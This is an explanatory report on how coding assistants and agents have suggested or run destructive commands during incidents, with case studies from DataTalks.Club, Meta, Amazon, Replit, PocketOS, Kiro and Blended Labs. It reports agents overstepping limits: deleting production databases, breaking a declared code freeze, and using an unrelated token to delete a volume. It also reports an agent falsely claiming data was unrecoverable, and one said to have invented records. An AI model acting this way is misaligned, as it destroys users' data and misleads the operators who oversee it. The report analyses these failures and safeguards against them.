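# Destructive commands suggested by coding assistants during operational incidents: how the errors arise and how to guard against them

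## How outages are repaired, and what makes a command destructive

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer technical questions and to write code and commands. People use these assistants both to build software and to keep it running. When a website stops loading or a database stops accepting writes, the person on duty can paste the error message into an assistant and ask what to run. Some assistants, called agents, can also run commands themselves through tools. Often the help is good, or at worst it wastes a few minutes. But occasionally the command does more harm than the original fault, by deleting a customer database, tearing down working servers or opening a private system to the internet.

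An operational incident is an unplanned fault in a live system that people are working to repair. It is an outage if customers lose the service. Production is the live system and the data that customers depend on. Most companies also keep test copies, and staging is the copy that most resembles production. The operator is the person responsible for production, who runs or approves commands.

### From the alert to the written review

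Google divides an incident into four stages, according to *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026). SREs, or site reliability engineers, are the staff who keep Google's services running. First, an alert reaches the engineer on call, who typically has five minutes to acknowledge it. The second stage is mitigation, which means stopping the harm to users, often before anyone knows the cause. After that, the engineers look for the underlying bug and fix it permanently. Finally, they write a review of what happened, called a postmortem.

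By design, the alert gives little information about the cause. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, recommends alerting on what customers experience, because alerts on a system's internal behaviour match user impact poorly. The engineer might learn that checkout is failing, for example, and then has to work out why.

Engineers work out what is wrong mostly by guessing and testing. Google's book chapter *Effective Troubleshooting* describes two ways to test a guess. The engineer can compare it with logs and measurements, which changes nothing, or "treat" the system, which means changing it and watching the result. Treating the system therefore alters production while the engineer is still diagnosing the fault, and the chapter notes that such tests can have side effects that distort later ones.

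The same chapter advises engineers facing a major outage to divert traffic away from a broken cluster, or switch off some subsystems to lighten the load, before they look for the root cause, and to save the logs for later. This is good advice if the available actions are easy to reverse. Google keeps a fixed list of standard mitigations such as draining traffic, rolling back a release, restarting and adding capacity. A small company without such a list has to improvise its remediation (any action meant to end the incident or repair its cause) when its staff understand the fault least, which is also when they are most tempted to ask an assistant.

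### Advice, approval and execution

An assistant can take part in this process in three ways. It can advise a person, who then types or pastes the command into a terminal; propose a command and wait for approval; or execute a command without anyone reviewing it first. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, uses a finer scale with five levels, from L0 (people do everything) to L4 (software handles the incident from start to finish). Advice corresponds to L1 and approval to L2. Execution without review covers L3, where the agent acts alone in well-defined situations, and L4.

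The modes differ in who picks the target. When the assistant only gives advice, the person chooses which terminal to paste the command into and may notice if it is the wrong one. When the person approves commands, the assistant has usually filled in the target already, and the person has to spot any mistake in it. When the assistant executes commands without approval, the person has no chance to catch a wrong target before the command runs.

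All three are in use. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's agent for responding to alerts needs human approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion article, Malesevic and Heiser add that agents also draft the postmortems. The attraction is speed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues found that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10%, and that AI-built dashboards cut it by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. These figures come from Google's measurements of its own tools and don't measure harm.

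Carlesso and Medrano Llamas walk through a simulated outage in the approval mode. The assistant reads the alert, examines logs and measurements, and proposes restarting the failing job. The engineer reviews the plan and approves it, but the restart fails. The assistant then finds that the other jobs in the same cluster are healthy, which suggests that the infrastructure isn't the cause, and traces the fault to a recent configuration change. The wrong first guess wasted only a little time, because a failed restart of a job that is already broken leaves things about where they were. If the assistant had first proposed deleting and recreating the job's storage, the same wrong guess could have been catastrophic.

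### Three tests

A command is destructive if it removes or overwrites data, infrastructure or protection, and simply reversing it would not undo the harm. Protection includes firewall rules and settings that block deletion. Restoring a firewall rule, for example, does not take back data that strangers copied while the rule was missing.

Whether a command is destructive depends on what it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether undoing it requires something the command itself removes. People tend to forget the third test. For example, a backup can't be used to recover data if it was stored on the disk that the command erased.

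| Command | What it reaches | How to undo it | How the undo can disappear too |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` on a directory | Everything beneath it, including other disks attached there | Restore a copy; file recovery is uncertain | The copy or the version history was in that directory |
| `DROP TABLE` | A database table and all its rows | Roll back before the change is final, if the database allows it; otherwise restore a backup | The only backup was another table in the same script's path |
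| `terraform destroy` | Every resource in Terraform's records for that project | Rebuild the servers; restore the data separately | The same project managed the backups |
| Deleting a Kubernetes volume claim | The claim and, by default, the storage behind it | Restore a copy held elsewhere | The backup files were on that volume |
| `git reset --hard` | Uncommitted edits to tracked files, and the branch's position | Recover committed work from Git's own log; uncommitted edits are gone | Someone deletes the repository as well |
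| Restarting the last healthy replica | The only working copy of a service | Start it again, if it will start | The broken copies needed it to recover |

A command's reach can be hard to see. `rm` deletes files on Linux and similar systems. Its `-r` option makes it descend into every subdirectory, and `-f` turns off all confirmation prompts. GNU's *rm*, the manual for the standard version, gives an example of how this goes wrong. Developers sometimes build software inside a throwaway directory and, for convenience, attach `/home`, where users keep their own files, inside it. Later they forget the attachment and delete the throwaway directory, which also deletes everything under `/home`. The command and the path were correct, but the path's contents had changed.

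Manuals for `rm` differ on whether deleted files can be recovered. According to GNU's manual, recovering a file's contents is usually possible. According to the manual page that Arch Linux publishes, it might be possible to recover some of the contents, given enough expertise or time. It is safer to plan around the second description, especially for a busy server that keeps writing new data over the space the old files occupied.

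Whether `DROP TABLE` can be undone depends on the database. In PostgreSQL, an operator can run it inside a transaction and roll it back before committing, but MySQL commits it immediately. `git reset --hard` returns a programmer's files to an earlier commit. It is fairly mild for anyone who commits often, because Git keeps commits for some weeks even after they are no longer on any branch, but it has no such copy of uncommitted edits.

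In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, deleting a "claim" can delete a disk, although the name sounds harmless. A claim is formally just a request for storage, and a program gets its disk through one. According to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, if the system created the storage automatically, the default policy is to delete the underlying disk along with the claim. An administrator can choose to retain the disk instead. Deletion also waits while a running program (a "pod") still uses the claim. During an incident, this delay can mislead an operator, who deletes a claim, sees that nothing happens, and then removes the stuck pod, which lets the postponed deletion go through.

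The tests can give different answers for the same command in different places. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes the command as a convenient way to clear away temporary development infrastructure, but one that people typically would not run on long-lived production objects. It saves money in staging but can end the business if run in production. A wrong-target error is a valid action applied to the wrong environment, path or resource, and it can happen even when whoever issues the command understands it. Voss's blog essay *The Command That Removed Too Much* lists familiar examples, such as dropping a table because the prompt looked like staging or running Terraform in the wrong workspace.

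A command's risk depends on when it runs as well as on whether it runs in staging or production. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point out that rolling back a program is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the same of taking a cluster out of service, which is low-risk on a normal day and high-risk when regional traffic peaks. A list of forbidden words would catch `rm -rf` but miss both of these cases. A dry run shows what a command would change without changing it, but doesn't necessarily show whether the command is safe to run at that moment.

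### What Terraform owns

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates cloud infrastructure from a written description called the configuration. The configuration might describe a server under the name "foo", while the cloud provider identifies the real machine only by an identifier such as i-abcd1234. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform links the two through a record called the state file. Terraform manages the resources listed in that file. HashiCorp's *State* notes that the file is stored by default on the computer where someone ran Terraform, and warns about losing it; the company recommends shared remote storage instead. If an engineer moves to a new laptop and leaves the file behind, Terraform has no record of the running servers and plans to create them all again. If the engineer then restores an old state file, Terraform can change or delete everything listed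 in it. When the state lists a database that the current configuration does not mention, Terraform plans to destroy the database, even during an ordinary update. Running `terraform destroy` removes all the resources in the state, whatever the operator intended. HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* shows the tool printing its plan first, with the words "There is no undo", and waiting for a typed "yes". The plan is accurate, but an operator who is wrong about which state file is loaded may still mistake it for a list of duplicates to delete.

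### Two accidents from 2017

People made these mistakes well before they could consult language models. In early 2017, two companies published unusually frank reviews of their own accidents. In both cases, someone caused the damage while trying to fix a different problem.

On 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services was investigating a slow billing process in S3, the company's storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that at 9:37 a.m. the engineer, who was authorised and following an established playbook, ran a command to remove a small number of servers. One input was wrong, so the command removed many more. Some of those servers supported the index that records the location of every object stored in the region. Others supported the subsystem that allocates space for new objects, and that subsystem cannot work without the index.

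As well as putting the servers back, AWS had to fully restart both subsystems. It had not done a full restart in its larger regions for many years, and the safety checks took longer than expected. S3 was back to normal at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. Other Amazon services that relied on S3 had also failed, and for the first two hours staff could not update individual entries on the company's public status page because the page's administration console depended on S3 too.

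Removing servers was routine, and S3 was designed to lose them without customers noticing. This removal was destructive because it left so little capacity, which is the last-healthy-replica problem on a very large scale. AWS changed the tool so that it now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an outage at the company, which hosts software projects. GitLab ran one main database server, the primary, and a second that continuously copied it. A surge in load, partly from suspected spam, made the second server fall so far behind that copying stopped. To restart copying, engineers had to empty the second server's data directory and copy the database again. They emptied the directory, but the copying program hung without any useful message. They changed settings,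 restarted the primary and tried again, but the program still hung.

At about 23:30 one engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left stray files behind, and wiped the directory again. This time the terminal was connected to the primary. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but about 300 GB of data was already gone.

The incident is best known for the deletion on the wrong machine, but the diagnosis was wrong too. A colleague who was not there that night later explained that the copying program normally waits in silence until the primary starts sending data. Neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's official documentation clearly described this, and the second deletion would not have fixed anything even on the correct server.

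GitLab could not restore the data from the second server, which had already been emptied as part of the repair. The regular backups did not exist because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. The receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting that error. GitLab instead restored the data from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for an unrelated test in staging. Copying it back took around 18 hours. GitLab lost the database changes made after the snapshot, and estimated the damage at roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

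GitLab chose to work on recovery and to make it more obvious which machine an engineer is using, rather than try to stop engineers from running dangerous commands. It argued that a safer substitute for `rm` would protect against one kind of slip and leave all the other ways of losing data. This argument has some merit, but AWS's minimum-capacity rule shows that a limit inside the tool can also be useful when the dangerous condition is easy to state.

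These accidents set a baseline for judging assistants. Authorised engineers, working on systems they ran every day, picked the wrong quantity in one case and the wrong machine in the other. A database deleted after an assistant's advice might have been deleted anyway, so the deletion alone does not show that the assistant raised the risk. To establish that, we need to know whether assistants make such errors more often than people do, or make them harder to catch.

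## Case reports: people who followed or approved an assistant's advice

Published accounts of accidents can show how an assistant's mistake gets past the person who could have caught it, though not how often assistants make mistakes. In three cases from February and March 2026, someone followed an assistant's advice or let its proposal go ahead. DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, lost its whole production system for a day. Meta exposed private data to its own staff, and Amazon had a fault on its retail website to which bad advice contributed. Only the DataTalks.Club case has a detailed review by the person involved.

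### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club and runs its course platform alone. In February 2026 the platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He described the accident in a post-mortem on his newsletter, alexeyondata, titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and in an interview with Rootly titled *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He teaches Terraform, so inexperience with the tool doesn't explain the accident.

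At the start of the evening of Thursday 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He wanted the new site to share the course platform's private network to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so he put both in one Terraform project. Claude Code rightly advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it.

He was also working on a new laptop, and Terraform's state file, which records the resources it manages, was still on the old one. He had assumed it was in shared storage. At about 10 p.m. he let Claude Code run `terraform plan`, which lists the changes Terraform would make, and then `terraform apply`, which makes them. He recalled in the Rootly interview that the plan listed about a hundred new resources, when he had expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so it was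 already creating them while he wondered why there were so many. He stopped it and asked. The agent replied that Terraform showed no existing infrastructure.

The course platform was still up, but an unknown number of duplicates were in the same AWS account as the real resources. Grigorev told Claude Code to use Amazon's command-line tool to identify the new resources and delete only those. He said in the interview that he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had found the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded right to him. Neither account describes him reading a list.

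While the deletion ran, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old laptop, including the state file, and copied the archive across. He pointed the agent to it so the agent could compare the old resources with the new ones. The cleanup was still running, though he thought it had finished. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the current one, and he did not notice.

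Soon afterwards the agent reported that it could not complete the deletion resource by resource and would run `terraform destroy`. It said that because Terraform had created the duplicates, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. At around 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the private network, the cluster that ran the application, the load balancers and the gateway machine used for administration. Grigorev found out when the course site stopped loading. In his timeline, he attributes the damage to an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's usual confirmation step.

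The agent's argument would have been sound earlier in the evening, when the state file listed only the duplicates. The missing state file had led to those duplicates, but the same command deleted the wrong target because the old file was back in place. Someone who reviewed only the text of the command could not have known whether it was safe to run.

### A backup he could not see

Grigorev was fairly calm at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. But the AWS console showed no snapshots. The event log listed the latest one as successful, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry. He had not known that deleting the database would also delete its automated snapshots.

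Around midnight he opened a support ticket, then upgraded to a support plan that promised a reply within an hour and added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff answered in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database. They also found one snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. They spent 40 to 60 minutes on the phone with him before passing the problem to an internal team. While he waited, he rebuilt the rest of the infrastructure fairly quickly with Terraform.

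AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev recreated the database from it. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He writes that AWS restored everything, but he doesn't say when the snapshot was taken. If it was the 2 a.m. snapshot, it would be missing anything students submitted during the following 21 hours.

The outcome could easily have been worse. Grigorev did not know that AWS kept a hidden copy, and while he waited he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. He had started to think about how to reconstruct the course then in progress, but he expected the data for the older courses to be lost permanently.

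### Who deleted the database?

Short accounts of the case attribute the deletion to different causes. Grigorev wrote on X that "Claude Code wiped our production database with a Terraform command", a post quoted by deepakness in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. A machine-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), also reports that Claude Code executed the commands. It mentions that Grigorev lost the data but not that he recovered it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, use the case as an opening example of an agent that ran `terraform destroy`. Fortune (2026) instead traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation.

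These versions differ mostly in what they omit. In both of Grigorev's longer accounts, the agent proposed the command and ran it, and he saw the proposal in time to object. It is less clear how actively he agreed. According to the post-mortem, he didn't stop it. In the interview, he remembers thinking that it made sense to delete everything at once, which Rootly describes as approval. The permission prompts were off, so the agent could run the command without his approval.

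The case therefore falls somewhere between approval and execution without review. A permission prompt would probably not have saved the database. Grigorev already considered the command sensible and believed the resources it affected were duplicates, so judging by his own account, he would probably have approved it. A prompt that named the state file, or showed that it had changed in the last few minutes, might have been more likely to stop him.

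Grigorev calls the accident his own fault and doesn't blame Claude. But he also says in the interview that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked his production state into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. This bears on whether the assistant raised the risk. His claim is believable because a person working alone would have unpacked the file and typed the command himself, so he would have known which state file was in use. Grigorev knew what the old state file listed, but he didn't know that it was now the one in use. Still, his claim is a judgement made in hindsight by someone who admits to overconfidence in his Terraform skills.

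### Meta: a wrong answer on an internal forum

In an incident at Meta, the assistant only gave advice, and a person carried out the harmful step. The Information first reported the incident in March 2026, using internal communications and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added a fuller response from the company.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval; according to The Verge, only the engineer was supposed to see it. An employee acted on the answer, which was inaccurate. This gave Meta staff access for almost two hours to company and user data they were not authorised to view. (ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the duration at over two hours.) Meta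 classed the event as a SEV1, its second-highest severity rating.

None of these accounts gives the question, the advice or the change the employee made. They also don't mention a fault that anyone was trying to repair, so there is little basis for calling this a failed remediation. They report that Meta resolved the problem, but not how.

The incident exposed data, but nobody reported that any was deleted. It still counts as destructive because the change removed a protection. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also relays that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access. That is more reassuring if Meta had good logs of who opened what, but the company has not published that detail.

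The Information wrote that the agent triggered the alert by taking action without approval. Clayton told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or doing other checks. A person made the change that opened the data, so Clayton is right on that narrow point. But posting the answer also had consequences. If the agent had sent it only to the engineer who asked, that engineer could have read it before anyone else relied on it, though he or she might not have spotted the error.

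The published facts don't show that the agent's answer was worse than a colleague's would have been. People often post wrong answers on company forums, and The Verge notes that a human could have given the same bad advice. The Verge also suggests that a human expert might have tested the advice further before sharing it, which seems plausible.

Clayton also said that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a footer labelling it as a bot's and the employee's own reply in the thread. Meta offered this as a defence of the system. If it is accurate, the employee did not mistake the agent for a trusted colleague, and knowing that the answer came from a bot did not lead to enough checking to prevent the exposure.

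### Amazon: advice from an outdated page

Amazon confirmed its case while trying to correct press coverage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, a Fortune report by Roytburg (2026), cites the Financial Times in describing four high-severity incidents on the company's retail site during one week in early March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, viewing their accounts or seeing prices. The Financial Times had connected the company's AI tools to the outages.

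Amazon replied in a public statement, which the newsletter Last Week in AWS dates to 11 March. The company said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said it had since fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

Amazon does not say which incident it was, what the engineer was working on, whether anything was already broken, or what the engineer ran or changed. It would be wrong to assume the advice caused the six-hour outage. Shoppers presumably lost some service, but Amazon mentions no lost data and gives no details of the recovery.

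Amazon also maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems allowed a user error to have a wider impact than it should have. A version of this argument is reasonable, since limiting how far a mistake can spread helps whatever its source. AWS responded in much the same way to its 2017 storage outage, by adding limits to the tool involved. But a missing limit and bad advice can both cause the same accident. If an engineer follows inaccurate advice from an AI tool and then breaks something, the accident is related to AI in the ordinary sense.

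Amazon's admission that an engineer followed bad AI advice deserves more trust than its account of how much that advice mattered. Amazon sells AI tools and was defending itself against a story about them, so it had little reason to invent the admission and an obvious reason to play down the advice's importance. Roytburg reports some evidence that people inside the company took the issue more seriously. According to the Financial Times, an internal document for the meeting that reviewed the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference beforehand. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that the company had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

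The outdated wiki makes it harder to say how much the assistant contributed to the mistake. An engineer who read the same page might have made the same mistake. But a wiki page usually shows when it was last edited, and an assistant's answer can leave that out. The word "inferred" also suggests that the page did not give the advice outright and that the tool filled in a step. Settling this would require comparing the page with the answer, and Amazon has published neither.

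### Why so few cases come from outages

None of these cases clearly shows an engineer asking an assistant for help during an outage, running what it suggested and making the outage worse. Grigorev came closest to repairing something, but his site was working until the repair. First-hand reviews of advice followed during a live outage are hard to find, if they exist.

Collections of AI incidents contain few cases, in any setting, in which a person followed a system's advice. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, sorted 487 publicly disclosed records by who took the harmful or potentially harmful step. An agent took it in 380 records, and a person acting on a system's output took it in 36. Of those 36, which are not limited to operations work, 31 ended in real harm.

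This shortage probably reflects how incidents are reported more than how often people run bad advice. Kumar and colleagues include a record only if it involves a feature specific to agents, such as tool use or retrieval, so they could exclude a case where an engineer pastes an error into a plain chatbot and runs the reply. Wang and colleagues count an event only if an agent acted through a tool and that action caused harm or served an attacker, which excludes commands that a person typed on an assistant's advice. More simply, an engineer who breaks production with a pasted command can write an honest postmortem without mentioning where the command came from, but it is much harder to leave out the agent when the agent ran the command.

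### Stale facts and missing transcripts

In the DataTalks.Club and Amazon cases, the advice depended on a fact that was no longer true. `terraform destroy` suited the state file that had been in the folder earlier, and the wiki presumably described Amazon's systems as they once were. Errors of this kind are likely to be more common during outages, when several people may be changing the system at once and the information an assistant has can go out of date within minutes. Meta has published too little about the advice in its case to show whether the same thing happened there.

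Grigorev and Amazon also both say that a mistake spread too far. Grigorev's single Terraform project covered the new site and the course platform, including the production database, and Amazon blamed its systems for letting an error have too broad an impact. This helps in designing safeguards but makes blame harder to assign, because almost any accident that has spread looks like a failure of containment, even if better advice would have prevented it.

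A single account from the person or company involved is also weak evidence of exactly what the assistant said. Grigorev's two versions differ slightly. In the post-mortem, the agent proposed `terraform destroy` because it would be cleaner and simpler; in the interview, it found deleting resources one by one "boring". A more important detail is uncertain for the same reason. Grigorev says he did not notice the agent unpack his archive over the current state file. The agent may have done this without comment, which would be a failure to disclose a dangerous change, or it may have reported the step in a line of output that he skipped, which would be a failure of attention by the operator. The two failures call for different remedies, and only a full record of the session could show which one occurred.

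Grigorev's account also cannot show whether the agent would have made the same choice on another night, or how many similar cleanups end well. He says that AI tools save him so much time that he does not want to go back to working without them. He has presumably had many sessions in which the agent changed his infrastructure without causing problems, but people do not write post-mortems about those sessions.

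## Case reports: assistants that ran the command themselves

Grigorev saw that `terraform destroy` was about to run and could have stopped it. In five other cases, from July 2025 to July 2026, an agent chose the destructive step and, as far as the published accounts show, nobody approved it first. Three were widely covered in the press: a Replit agent's deletion of a database at SaaStr, a Cursor agent's deletion of PocketOS's data, and an interruption at Amazon Web Services involving Amazon's own tool, Kiro. The other two are each known from only one person's account.

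### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He posted about the work daily on X. Nobody had reported an outage when, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles.

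Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes until further notice. But the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. SaaStr also had not realised that the preview version of the app used the same database as the live one. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent broke another freeze on 20 July, seconds after he had posted that such freezes were impossible to enforce.

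The agent then made a second serious error by telling Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature as covering database changes (The Stack, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

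A false statement of this kind can do as much damage as the deletion, because an operator who believes it may give up on data that is still recoverable. SaaStr writes that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged it had he known then what he had since learned.

Lemkin and much of the press said that the agent lied. A simpler explanation of the rollback claim is that, without documentation, the agent had no accurate information and generated a plausible answer. It is also doubtful that the agent invented records to hide the deletion, though inventing them would be a problem in any case. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses for insurers, describes about 4,000 fabricated user records that appear to have masked the deletion. But The Register and TechTarget both place Lemkin's complaints about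 fake data before the deletion, and The Register lists the 4,000 fictional people as a separate error.

The Stack is sceptical of the affair because Lemkin never published his full prompts and because "production" overstates the status of an app he had started days earlier. The second point is a fair one about the stakes, but the mechanism would have worked the same way on an older and more valuable database.

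Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Replit now documents a setup where the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases looks like the more important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

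### PocketOS: a token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data on Railway, a hosting company. The main source for what happened is a long post on X by PocketOS's founder, Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

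The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging and set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway "volume", a virtual disk. For this it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to give instructions to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

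The fault under repair was in staging, and no customer had noticed it. Deleting a disk and creating a new one can be a reasonable repair in a test environment. Here the deletion was a wrong-target error, and the token had removed the barrier that might have made it harmless.

The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. Railway stored them with the volume and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS restored the newest copy stored elsewhere, which was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from client firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

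Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, but his customers were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls this a 30-hour outage, which differs slightly from Crane's account, and puts the eventual recovery at two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

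In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster. He does not say which set of backups Railway used.

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all had reason at first to think recent data was gone, but all three got it back. In each case, the agent, the console or the provider's first reply was misleading about what could be recovered. It would still be rash to count on recovery, since people whose data came back after a public outcry may be luckier than most.

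### Who was to blame at PocketOS?

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangement. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they are built into the platform and affect every customer with production data there. He complains that neither Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive actions nor his project's explicit safety rules stopped the agent. He deferred the question of the model's responsibility to a later article. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

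He assigns little blame to himself, and Computing reports that many people on X disagreed. PocketOS had kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and had no recent backup outside Railway. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious what they could access, and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that nobody could restrict a token by environment or by operation. Crane seems to be wrong about environments, since Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one project or to one environment within it. A staging-only token would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS needed to manage domains, presumably live ones, and none of the tokens on Abdelwahab's list is described as allowing domain changes while forbidding deletion, so Crane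 seems to be right about operations.

Railway acknowledged that volumes deleted in its dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours (a soft delete), while deletions through its API took effect at once. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet the company's API documentation described this behaviour, and eleven days earlier another customer had lost a database volume in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that the API deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS case, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions through the API.

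Abdelwahab also argues that agents are a new kind of user. He writes that a person knows production and staging mean different things and stops to ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to carry on. This is too generous to people, since GitLab's engineer knew the difference between the two database servers and still wiped the wrong one. The agent's search for a token in the PocketOS case does look unusual. An engineer with a credential problem in staging could also have searched unrelated files for a key and used it to delete a disk, but most would probably have asked a colleague first.

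### Kiro: Amazon and the Financial Times

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system in mid-December, and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that the tool had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their AWS spending.

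A senior AWS employee told the paper that engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention" in at least two recent outages. If this describes the December event accurately, Kiro was trying to fix an issue and its attempted fix caused the outage. Nobody has published what the issue was.

In a post that GeekWire identifies as "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI", Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions (in mainland China, according to The Decoder) and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

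These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, and mostly over whether to call what happened an AI error. Amazon's post calls the interruption brief, but it doesn't dispute the figure of 13 hours or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper's sources also emphasise permissions. Employees said AI tools had the same access as the engineer using them, and that the engineers in these two cases did not need the usual approval from a second person.

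The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but it does not explain why Kiro did so. Amazon says the same issue could arise with any developer tool or with manual action, and a person with that role could have deleted the environment. It is less clear whether an engineer would have chosen to do so on a live system with an unspecified problem. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

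Accounts of the second outage are even less clear. Three employees said it involved Q Developer, an older Amazon assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In a later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event impacted AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true only if the second event happened but did not affect AWS's customer-facing services.

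Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This is a sensible response to the permissions problem, and it implies that one engineer working with an agent was not enough of a check.

### Two cases with weaker sourcing

The only source for the first case is the operator's own account, Blended Labs' *How I took down prod*. On 29 June 2026, an agent was investigating why one of the company's services kept failing to deploy when it noticed two blocks of configuration in different files that defined the same thing. It told the operator that it would remove one, and pushed the change to the company's Git repository before he could press Escape to stop it.

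The company used Flux, a program that checks a repository every few minutes and changes a Kubernetes cluster to match. Flux was configured to delete anything in the cluster that was no longer in the repository. The "duplicate" was the root configuration, which listed everything else, including Flux's own setup. Flux had already deleted it when the operator typed "wait, don't delete that".

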